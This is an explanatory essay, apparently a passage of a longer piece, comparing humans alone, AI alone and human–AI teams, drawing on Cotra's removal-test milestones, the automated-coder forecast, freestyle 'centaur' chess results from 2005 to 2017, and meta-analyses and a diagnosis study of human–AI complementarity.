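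The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee in every possible situation, so it does not predict that a particular hospital's doctors will do badly with a particular AI. It also applies only to rules whose inputs are two probabilities, while a doctor who reads the AI's reasons has more information. Even so, Peng and colleagues mention a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, in which most studies of humans working with AI did not show complementarity.

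### Removing the people from a whole industry

Companies need to know whether people still add anything to a whole line of work, made up of many interdependent tasks. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, proposed three milestones for this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Each is a removal test, based on how output would change if the humans were taken away.

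AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when machines can produce something without any humans, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would slow the industry down more than removing all the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise productivity. Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, where she considers a human who defers to the computer on every move "pure deadweight".

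The loss from removing humans and the loss from removing machines can add up to more than 100%. In farming, Cotra points out that tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people, so output would fall to zero. She also estimates that output would fall by well over 90% if people farmed like medieval peasants. These losses total more than 190% because farmers and their machines each make the other far more productive.

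Let *T* be what people and machines produce together, *P* what the people produce alone and *M* what the machines produce alone. Removing the humans reduces output by a share *1 − M/T*, and removing the machines reduces it by a share *1 − P/T*. These losses add up to 100% only if *P + M* equals *T*, meaning that each side contributes separate work. If each side can produce nearly everything alone, the losses add up to much less. With *P* at 80, *M* at 90 and *T* at 100, removing the humans reduces output by 10% and removing the machines by 20%, a total of 30%.

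This notation also shows which humans, if any, each milestone compares AI with. Adequacy requires only *M > 0*, so it involves no human baseline. Parity requires *1 − P/T > 1 − M/T*, which reduces to *M > P*. So parity compares AI working alone with people who have no AI, even though the definition describes an industry in which people and AI work together. Supremacy requires *M > T*, so it compares AI working alone with people who use the same AI.

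Parity can therefore arrive while people are still extremely valuable. If people alone produced 10 units, AI alone 12 and both together 100, AI would have reached parity, but laying off all the people would cut output by 88%. Supremacy is much harder to reach, because people who work with AI can match it by deferring to it. Cotra's version allows for this by counting the overhead of dealing with humans and the cost of keeping them alive. So in an industry where AI output is excellent but people cost little and approve it quickly, supremacy might arrive late or not at all.

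Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary" and places it somewhat beyond parity. She thinks agents left to do all the research now would probably get stuck within weeks, though she would not be totally shocked if AI had already reached adequacy in AI research. She guesses that adequacy will come within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the last step to be quick because parity would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. She says adequacy would be hard to notice when it arrived, because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI was barely able to do it.

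Cotra's most extreme removal test removes every human. In an earlier Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, she describes a "completely self-sufficient AI population" that could keep copying itself indefinitely if all humans died. Robots would have to run the power stations, mine quartz and make chips. Passing this test depends on how widely people use AI and robots as well as on what AI can do. Cotra considers this an advantage because she expects chip makers and AI companies to automate as soon as they can. She thought such a population was more likely than not to exist within ten years.

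Cotra later debated the idea with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, whose median estimate was 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they also discuss weaker versions in which some people remain, such as a thousand unskilled workers who follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people.

Lee raises a difficulty for every removal test. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work much of it out by trial and error. If she is right about the trial and error, output might fall to nothing in the first month and recover over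 the following years. The size of the loss would then depend on when it is measured, so a removal test that states no period doesn't determine how large the loss is.

### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a removal test as its main milestone for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an "automated coder" arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Giving up AI would leave the company with *P*, and laying off the engineers would leave it with *M*. It would prefer the layoffs when *M* is greater than *P*, so the milestone marks parity for software engineering. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

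A footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder more exactly, as an AI that, if dropped into the present day, would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders without AI. The AI can use at most 5% of the company's computing power, since a company could otherwise make up for a weak AI by running an enormous number of copies. This definition is stricter about dates than the layoff version because "present day" ties the comparison to human coders at the time of writing.

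The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update suggests how much people might still matter when the automated coder arrives. It estimates AI's uplift to coding at that point, meaning the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. Kokotajlo's median in the project's simple model is 20, and its full model gives 32. At an uplift of 20, engineers with AI produce 20 times as much as engineers without it, so removing the AI would cut output by 95%. At this threshold, AI alone produces only as much as the engineers alone, so laying off the engineers would also cut output by 95%. Cotra's full automation of AI research, where firing the staff slows progress by less than a quarter, is much more advanced. The 95% and the quarter are not directly comparable, however, because programming is only part of AI research, and losing most of it would slow overall progress by less than 95%.

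Kokotajlo's simple forecast assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially, doubling every five months. He estimates that the uplift is now 2. To reach an uplift of 20, the uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting point is uncertain, though. He cites a METR study that found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because of who volunteered, and a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4. Starting from 1.2 would give about 33 months, and starting from 4 about 13. These estimates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

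A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the choice between dropping AI and laying off engineers is "purely hypothetical" and that no company faces it. A company that did either would fall behind its competitors, so imagining both outcomes would not settle a dispute about whether the milestone had passed. Long after the milestone, companies might dismiss their engineers without much harm, but that would not show when they would first have preferred doing so to dropping AI. One of the forecasters acknowledged the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying that the alternatives they had considered "all seemed worse".

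The objection is strong, and the project's own estimates support it. If either choice would cut the company's coding output by about 95%, no manager will ever make it, so a survey of managers would only collect guesses about the result.

Another reader proposed watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches what it pays its engineers. Accountants can observe this, and unlike layoffs, it isn't affected by labour laws. But spending on a tool reflects its price, not how much the company would lose without it. If competition made AI very cheap, a company might be unable to work without it and still spend far more on salaries than on AI.

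A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that the milestone had arrived, and whether AI might make development 10 or 100 times faster before companies could lay off their engineers. According to the project's August figures, AI would already have made coding about 20 times faster when the milestone arrived, and the engineers would still be worth keeping.

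A company could estimate *P* and *M* without laying anyone off by giving the same software project to engineers without AI and to AI agents without engineers, then comparing what they produced in a month. This would be expensive, and a month might be too short to show whether the agents could maintain a large program for years. But the company would be comparing measured output, whereas people answering the layoff question have to imagine it.

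## Chess played by humans and engines together

Chess has the longest record of people, computers and teams of the two competing at the same task. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. That match could count as the point when machines overtook the best unaided human player. But people using chess programs, called engines, kept beating engines playing alone for years. The date when machines overtook humans at chess therefore depends on whether the humans can use engines, and the later date is much harder to determine.

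Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game. He hoped it would raise the standard of play, eliminate blunders, and show spectators how strong players and programs choose their moves. He played the first match in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and was given the engine Fritz 5 and the database program ChessBase 7.0. They agreed to consult the database of past games only in the third and fourth games, and the engine in the other four. The match ended 3–3.

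León held more such events until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won three in a row, then lost to Vladimir Kramnik and remarked that people overestimate the computer's importance and that "you still have to play good chess". These matches could not show whether a person with an engine was better than an engine alone, because both players always used an engine. Vinge's 1993 proposal to admit human–computer teams to tournaments would have allowed that comparison, but nobody ran a large open event of that kind until 2005.

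### What a chess rating measures

Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which predicts results. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan explains that the system rests on one idea: a given gap in rating corresponds to a given share of the points. In the common version, a player rated *x* points above an opponent should score a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*x*/400)) of the points, with a draw worth half. Equally rated players should score 50% each, and a player rated 200 points higher should score just under 76%. After an event, a player who scored more than predicted gains rating points, and one who scored less loses some.

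On the rating scale of FIDE, the world chess federation, players call someone rated 2200 or higher a "master", and the grandmaster title requires 2500. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in May 2014, then the highest rating any human had achieved. Regan puts engines at "far over 3000".

A rating is meaningful only among the players whose results went into it. FIDE's ratings and those of the United States Chess Federation (USCF) have drifted apart, and correspondence chess and computer-assisted chess have their own lists. The online chess server Infinity Chess rated teams on their results from 2005 to 2013 and ranked the Italian Eros Riccio first, with 2755. That is lower than Carlsen's rating and far lower than an engine's, but it measures only Riccio's results against other players, most of whom also had computers.

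### Nickel against Hydra

One of the first good tests of an assisted human against a strong machine was a two-game correspondence match between Arno Nickel, a Berlin publisher and correspondence grandmaster, and Hydra, a chess computer in Abu Dhabi. Hydra had many processors and special chess hardware, and its makers intended it to succeed Deep Blue. Nickel's annotated *Nickel – Hydra* dates the first game to September 2004. He played the 16-processor version, Hydra Chimera, and after six months he had won both games.

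In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, Lutzenberger interviewed Nickel about his match against Hydra, shortly before Hydra played the English grandmaster Michael Adams. Nickel said that correspondence players have full access to engines and databases. He thought Hydra had gone wrong in quiet positions, where the choice of direction matters more than calculation. Hydra had plenty of time, but he said more time did not help once it had "got the wrong idea". He guessed that Adams, who would have no computer, might draw his match 3–3.

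Adams, then ranked seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ to Hydra Scylla, the 32-processor version of Hydra. Nickel's best over-the-board rating, 2128, is below master level, but with engines and half a year he beat an older version, so the comparison is not perfect. He later drew with Hydra Scylla in a game that lasted five months and ended in December 2005. No unaided player ever beat Hydra over the board. In 2005, then, Hydra was much stronger than the best unaided players, but not stronger than a good correspondence player with engines and months to think.

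### The freestyle tournaments

From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group, the Abu Dhabi company behind Hydra, sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments on the server of the German company ChessBase. The magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* organised them, and players know them as the PAL/CSS tournaments. Participants could use any engine, book, database or human adviser, or let an engine play by itself. People soon called the teams of humans and engines centaurs. Total prize money was $132,000, according to a history that Ozymandias (2019) posted on a forum for centaur players.

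Both Hydra machines entered the main round of the first tournament, along with 41 other participants, and both failed to reach the quarter-finals. Chimera, playing alone, scored 3½ out of 8, and Scylla, with a human intervening, scored 4. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) quotes the Hydra team as saying it had installed Scylla two days before the start and had not fully tested it, so the half-point difference is not evidence of whether the human helped. An entry under the name ZackS won the round with 6½. Only one machine playing without human help reached the quarter-finals, and according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a lesser machine completely outclassed it.

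Many spectators suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, was behind ZackS. After the final, the team turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with USCF ratings of 1685 and a little under 1400. They beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2½ points to 1½. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) notes that some opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 points lower should score about three points in 1,000 games, so the players' own ratings had little effect on the results.

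Cramton and Stephen describe their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers, mainly with the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and tables of perfect play for five-piece endings. For each move they picked a few candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. They divided the lines between them, and when one found something strong they went through it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They also knew which positions each engine tended to misjudge, and Stephen had played over 10,000 engine games on the server. They considered themselves good at getting past the "horizon effect", in which a program misses something just beyond its search depth.

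Their decisive win over Dobrov shows several of these habits. They reached an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and on move 16 played an idea he had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. Because each move adds a few seconds, they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start, while Dobrov was down to about 54 of his 60 minutes. On move 23 almost every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. They chose a queen move instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his pawns. In the earlier model, overriding the engine like this helps only if the overrides fall mostly on the engine's mistakes, and one win cannot show that the engines' move was worse. Three years later ChessBase listed Cramton, under a new name, among those who had reached the final of the eighth tournament, so luck alone is unlikely to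 explain their 2005 result.

### Did a person play for the Hydra team in 2006?

A person and an engine playing together seem to have won the second tournament, in the spring of 2006, although lists of champions often give Hydra as the winner. The winning entry, Zor_champ, had the same name as the Hydra that played without human involvement in 2005. Zorchamp was the online name of the Hydra project's sponsor, an experienced computer-chess player who built his own opening books. In ChessBase's *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*, Nickel writes that the sponsor "played as a centaur" and did not rely completely on Hydra. But Nickel partly assumes this, and nobody published a record of which moves the sponsor chose, so the result counts only tentatively as a team victory.

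Even so, engines alone did very well. Vigi Varkey won the main round with 7½ out of 8 by letting the engine Rybka play without interference. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, came second in the final with a team, and an unassisted Rybka came third.

The shorter time limit in the second tournament had probably helped the engines. Each side had 45 minutes plus five seconds per move, compared with 60 minutes plus 15 seconds in the first. Teams lost time to discussion, and one Czech entry with four players and six computers was in constant danger of running short. For the third tournament the organisers went back to the longer limit, expressly so that humans could play a more constructive part. That was reasonable for a sport, but it means the organisers chose the conditions of the later events to help the teams. They could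 equally have chosen 15-minute games, in which Nickel thought the programs would probably have managed without human advice.

| Event | Winning entry | Who played |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, June 2005 | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three PCs |
| 2nd, spring 2006 | Zor_champ | Hydra and, by Nickel's account, its sponsor |
| 3rd, July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich's team |
| 4th, October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
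| 5th, 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen |
| 6th, June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich |
| 7th, 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
| 8th, April 2008 | Ultima | Eros Riccio |

The sixth tournament repeated the pattern of the second. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that "Mission Control", a 32-processor computer playing by itself, won a preliminary round with 112 participants. It came sixth in the final, which the Rajlichs won, according to *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). Nickel later observed that teams did better in events where everyone plays everyone than in open events where they learned who their opponents were at short notice. An engine playing by itself does not prepare for its opponent, but a person with a day to prepare can look for openings that a particular engine handles badly.

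The centaurs' eight wins in eight tournaments are weaker evidence than they look, because the entrants were not evenly divided. In a similar event in 2014, about 83% of the field were centaurs. If four-fifths of the entrants in 2005–2008 were centaurs too, and they were no better than engines alone, centaurs would still have won all eight about one time in six. The engines also had human help. Their owners chose the hardware and prepared the opening books, and a grandmaster had written Hydra's. The tournaments therefore compared human judgement during the game with human judgement before it.

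### Regan's comparison of moves

Because tournament wins are few, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured the moves themselves. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) compares 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS events with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. A performance is one entry's games in one event, provided they contain at least 100 moves. Of the computer performances, 425 came from international computer tournaments and 424 from matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against one another.

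He then had a stronger engine, Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, analyse every position to a fixed depth, and ranked the 1,699 performances in three ways. The first ranking used the share of moves that matched Stockfish's choice. The second used the average error, which is how much worse Stockfish rated a move than the best one, in pawns. The third scaled this error down in positions where one side was already ahead, because people make larger raw errors when they are winning or losing. For both error measures, he left out positions in which either side led by more than three pawns.

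In the first ranking, teams held eight of the top ten places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. An even contest would have given them about 50 of the top 100. On average error, raw or scaled, they fell slightly short of an even result. Regan attributes the shortfall to the CEGT engines, which made smaller errors than the engines in all the other computer events.

The two results are compatible, because a team can match Stockfish's move more often than an engine does and still have a larger average error. In an invented example, a team that matches Stockfish on 70 moves in 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the others has an average error of 0.03 pawns. An engine that matches only 60 but loses a twentieth of a pawn on each of the others has an average error of 0.02. Teams may have found the best move more often but lost more when they missed it, because of time trouble or mistyped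 moves. This is a guess, but Nickel lists both among the centaurs' weaknesses. The time controls may also have mattered. The CEGT engines had two hours for the first 40 moves and another hour for the next 20, while most freestyle games allowed 60 to 90 minutes plus a small increment.

Regan's analysing engine rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players had. He argues that it can still tell better play from worse, just as a net can be used to compare how many particles are in two bodies of water even if most slip through. An earlier version of his study, from 2010, used the engine Rybka 3, which may have favoured the teams because many of them had used earlier versions of Rybka. To remove this bias, he switched to Stockfish, which existed during the tournament years only as its ancestor, Glaurung. He also ran comparisons that included engines from the five years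 after 2008, which he says is biased against the teams because those programs were newer. The teams still kept their lead in matching moves.

A further limit of any study of this kind is that agreement with a later engine measures how engine-like the play was. If Stockfish 4 misjudged a team's best ideas at that depth, they would count as errors. The study supports the conclusion that teams in 2005–2008 played at least roughly as well as engines alone and often found the strongest move more reliably, but it doesn't show that the teams were much better than the engines.

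### From 2013 to 2017

The economist Tyler Cowen drew on Regan's earlier findings for his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, which used freestyle chess as a model for how people might work with machines. By the end of that year, he and others doubted that the model would last. Engines had become so strong that it was getting hard to see any major advantage for centaurs, and Cowen thought they were unlikely to keep a significant one much longer.

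The Freestyle Battle ran from February to April 2014. Its 30 invited players each met all the others over 29 rounds, with 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) is the tournament director's report after 18 rounds. Before each round, players could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine usually did, three did so occasionally, and two always let an engine play.

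In the 96 games between a centaur and an engine, the centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, a score of 53½ to 42½. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 40 rating points. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs roughly from slightly below zero to a little over 80 points, so chance could just about account for the whole lead.

The colours also exaggerated the centaurs' lead. Centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%, a lead of about 30 rating points. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished if they gained nothing there. This fits the explanation that the humans helped by preparing. In *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, the player who finished second describes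 choosing an opening line against an automatic engine because its play was predictable.

Results also depended heavily on the engine and its hardware. A private engine, Cryptic, which two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on 16- and 20-core machines, played 30 of the 96 games, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. Against all the other engines the centaurs scored 58%. Some of those engines belonged to centaur players who were busy that evening and left the engine to play for them on whatever machines they owned.

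Nickel gives an example of what a human could add during play, and of what happened when a player trusted the engines too far. In a ninth-round game, the player with Black could have won with a queen check that led to a rook sacrifice, but the engines he consulted rated it no better than a draw, so he simplified and drew. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes on a four-core computer to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes. When Nickel's testers played the first few obvious moves on the board and let Stockfish continue from there, it found the sacrifice in about half a minute, so a person who suspected that the check was interesting could have steered the engine to the answer. Black's opponent did notice the check, because his engine, Komodo, happened to be analysing it.

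People also lost points that engines would not have lost. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games from the tournament that turned on a mistyped move, an engine bug, or a player who resigned under time pressure in a position only slightly worse. Removing such games is sensible for judging the quality of the analysis, but less sensible for judging whether a human should be involved, because people make typing mistakes.

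Anson Williams and his helpers, playing as Intagrand, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20½ points from 29 games, one point ahead of Alcala, according to the table in The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

The result was different three years later, when Infinity Chess held an "Ultimate Challenge" from 21 April to 20 May 2017 with a prize fund of $20,000. An engine, Zor, came first, and the best centaur, a German entry under the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third. In 2014 the correspondence player Roland del Rio had played under that name and finished seventh.

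During the tournament, Kasparov told Cowen in an interview that he was confident a human–machine team with an appropriate operator could beat the strongest computers. This claim is hard to refute, because one can always say that the third-placed team had the wrong operator. But by then the burden of proof had shifted to those who believed such an operator existed, and the tournament so far was evidence against them. In 2018 the writer James Bridle went further, saying that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. That was a fair description of ZackS and Hydra in June 2005, 13 years earlier.

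Software now does part of the operator's former job. A centaur's most useful decision was often which engine to believe when two disagreed. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, February 2024), Cowen wrote that engines had long been so strong that this decision no longer made sense, but that it mattered again once there were engines that work on very different principles, such as Stockfish and AlphaZero. Now, he wrote, a program makes the choice. His example is a program in which the researcher Tom Zahavy combined many diverse chess systems, in the hope that together they could handle puzzles that defeat an ordinary engine.

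### Correspondence chess and the skills that counted

Correspondence chess still allows engines and gives players days to think about a move, so it might be the best place to look for a remaining human contribution. Nickel stayed near the top for many years. In January 2020 he had a correspondence rating of 2626 and ranked ninth in the world, and he won team gold medals in 2011, 2016 and 2019. His over-the-board rating remained that of a strong club player. His success shows that some people are consistently better than others at using engines in slow games.

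A high ranking in correspondence chess doesn't show that a player is better than the engines. Both players use computers, so the results compare one human-engine team with another, as at León. A player could be ninth in the world because he adds more than his rivals do, because he interferes less with his engine, or because he has better hardware and more patience. Only a game against an engine running alone for the same number of days would distinguish these explanations, and the best-known games of this kind, Nickel's against Hydra, are over 20 years old.

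Draws make the question harder still. In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, about 67% of all games were drawn, as were 72.5% of those between two centaurs. Nickel thought better hardware was narrowing the gap between players, because ordinary four-core computers now handled many endings without error. In 2015 he wrote an article on what he called "the draw problem" in correspondence chess. Suppose, with invented figures, that 19 games in 20 are drawn and one player wins four out of five of the rest. He scores 51.5%, a lead of only ten Elo points, though he is clearly the better player. As more games are drawn, it becomes almost impossible to tell from the score whether the human contributes anything.

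In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) studied centaur chess and found that AI substitutes for traditional human chess skills while making new, complementary ones valuable. Their evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, but the tournament results are consistent with it. Cramton and Stephen's ratings did not predict their results. Ozymandias writes that the first freestyle events destroyed the belief that a grandmaster with a good computer must be the best player. Nickel says that the "somewhat computer-illiterate" chess masters did not do well in those years, though he thought they had since learned a good deal. The skills that helped were knowing the engines' faults, dividing up the analysis, keeping time in reserve and preparing openings.

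An evaluator who sets an AI-assisted baseline by recruiting the best unaided experts and giving them the AI may end up with a weaker team than if they had chosen modest experts who know the tool well. In 2005, a baseline of grandmasters who were new to engines would have made machines appear to overtake assisted humans earlier than they did. Chess players found the better operators because anyone could enter the tournament and win $10,000. An evaluator who picks the participants in advance has no such way of finding them.

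### How long the teams were ahead

Centaurs were ahead of engines by June 2005 in games of about an hour a side, and in Nickel's match an assisted player was ahead in slow games some months earlier. These were the first tests, so the lead may have begun earlier. Centaurs were probably ahead between 1997 and 2005 too, since engines were weaker then, but no event in that period pitted teams against engines alone on any significant scale.

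Teams of humans and engines stopped outperforming engines alone sometime between 2014 and 2017. In early 2014 the teams were ahead, but by a margin that may have been zero. In spring 2017 an engine won, and the top team came third. Teams probably led for at least nine and at most about 12 years from the first freestyle tournament. Their lead shrank over that time and always depended on the conditions. Fast games favoured engines from the start, as in 2006, while longer games, known opponents and the white pieces favoured the teams.

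The 2017 end of this range rests on one tournament, without game-by-game figures for centaurs against engines. There is little evidence from 2008 to 2014. Ozymandias, writing in 2019, could name only three sponsored events worth mentioning in the previous decade, and one of them, in 2010, had a time limit so short that a team could not finish a game. Sponsorship dropped off at about the time the results became interesting. Almost all the accounts come from people with a stake in these events. Nickel competed in the tournaments, directed one and promoted the format. ChessBase sold engines and ran the server, and the PAL Group paid for both Hydra and the prizes. They reported the engines' successes freely, so I see no reason to doubt the results, but nobody could run matches on identical hardware with and without a person.

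### Amodei's "centaur phase" for software

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that software was already in its centaur phase. He said that demand for software engineers might even rise during that phase, but that the phase could be very short. The Argentine news site Infobae reported the interview in Spanish. In its account of the reasoning, AI first does part of the work under human supervision, then does all of it under supervision, and finally no longer needs supervision. Chess took 15 or 20 years to go through these stages, and software might take only a few.

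Chess supports part of the argument. A team can outperform its engine for years and then lose that advantage without anyone noticing exactly when. Software can also take over particular human jobs within the team, as it did with choosing between engines. However, the figure of 15 or 20 years matches the whole period from Deep Blue to 2017, and nobody tested teams against engines for the first eight of those years. The figure also doesn't show how quickly the change would happen in another field.

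In 2018, people already disagreed about how long pairing humans with machines would remain useful. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) relayed the writer Gwern Branwen's claim that no such pairing would be useful for more than ten years, because the humans would become a liability. A commenter replied that it is not so easy to generalise from a game with limited options and full information.

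The main weakness of the analogy between chess and work such as programming is that both chess players see everything that matters in a position, so a person can offer an engine better judgement but no facts it lacks. A programmer may know what a customer meant by a vague request, or why a colleague wrote a strange piece of code ten years ago. An AI system could learn such things by asking or by reading the company's records, but until it does, the person has something to contribute even if the AI writes better code.

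Chess also has fixed scoring and probably a limit on how well it can be played. Almost everyone who studies the game believes that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, and computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. As engines approach that limit, there is less for a person to improve. Nobody knows of a similar limit for software. When programs become cheaper to write, companies may attempt larger ones, and people may find new work in deciding what to build. AI may come to do that work too, but the chess record is not a basis for predicting when.

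Chess also provides no evidence about Amodei's claim that demand for engineers might rise before it falls, because freestyle teams earned their places by winning games and the number of teams depended on sponsors. Employers also consider what an engineer costs, so AI could reach supremacy in software, in Cotra's sense, before or after AI alone would beat a team in a contest.

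## Experiments with people alone, AI alone and both together

Experimenters can test the same AI with and without a person, which nobody managed to do on identical hardware in chess. In the fullest version, they give the same tasks to people with no tools, people with reference works and web search, people with an AI system, and the AI system alone. They assign people to groups at random, so any difference between those groups' scores comes from the tools or from chance.

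Uplift is how much AI improves people's performance, measured by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. It usually looks smaller if the people without AI can search the web.

Few experimenters run all four conditions, because each added condition takes more participants or more of their time. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the common comparisons in clinical trials, each of which covers only two conditions, such as physicians with a model and physicians without one. A hospital that ran only that comparison could find a large uplift without learning that the model alone would have scored higher than the physicians using it.

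### Average results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They included only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

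People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. However, people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. On average, an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better to use whichever of those two scored higher. The table shows how this second comparison varied.

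| Experiments | Team against its better member (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only about 10% of the comparisons came from creation tasks, and the gain in those tasks could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that much creative work includes routine parts that AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In the decision tasks, the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision and the person had the final say, which helps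 only if the person overrides the AI mostly when it is wrong.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone mattered even more. One set of experiments used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

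If that pattern holds over time, AI that overtakes unaided people at a decision task will usually overtake people who use it at about the same time. In chess, the two events were at least 17 years apart. Practice may explain the difference, since the best freestyle players knew their engines well, while most participants in experiments are using the AI for the first time.

The experiments' results also varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Because each experiment had to score the person alone and the AI alone, the analysis leaves out tasks that neither could do without the other.

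In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor about generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and they will do so again as new papers appear. Hardly any of the 420 papers were in the earlier set. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone, so the pattern was the same with newer AI.

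The second figure rests on little evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (under 9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and those experiments may differ from the rest. As a sanity check, the researchers reviewed the agents' work on a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. They also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they treat this as a hypothesis for new experiments because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

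### A diagnosis study with all four conditions

In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers tested AMIE, a language model they had adapted for diagnosis, on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal presents these difficult cases as puzzles with a known answer. Two of 20 American internal-medicine physicians worked on each case. Each first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without reference materials. One then revised the list with web search and other medical resources, and the other revised it with AMIE. The physicians with AMIE could also search, but did so in under 5% of tasks.

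| Who made the list | Right diagnosis anywhere in the list | AMIE's lead | Right diagnosis ranked first | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians without tools | 33.6% | 25.5 points | 15.9% | 13.3 points |
| Physicians with search | 44.5% | 14.6 points | 24.3% | 4.9 points |
| Physicians with AMIE | 51.8% | 7.3 points | 25.2% | 4.0 points |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | | 29.2% | |

AMIE's lead over the physicians shrank with each tool they were given. On the diagnosis ranked first, ordinary search closed nearly two-thirds of the gap, and AMIE helped the physicians barely more than search did. AMIE still led physicians with search by about 15 cases out of 302, a difference that could be due to chance. On this measure, the evidence that AMIE diagnoses better than doctors is therefore strong for unaided doctors but rather weak for doctors with search.

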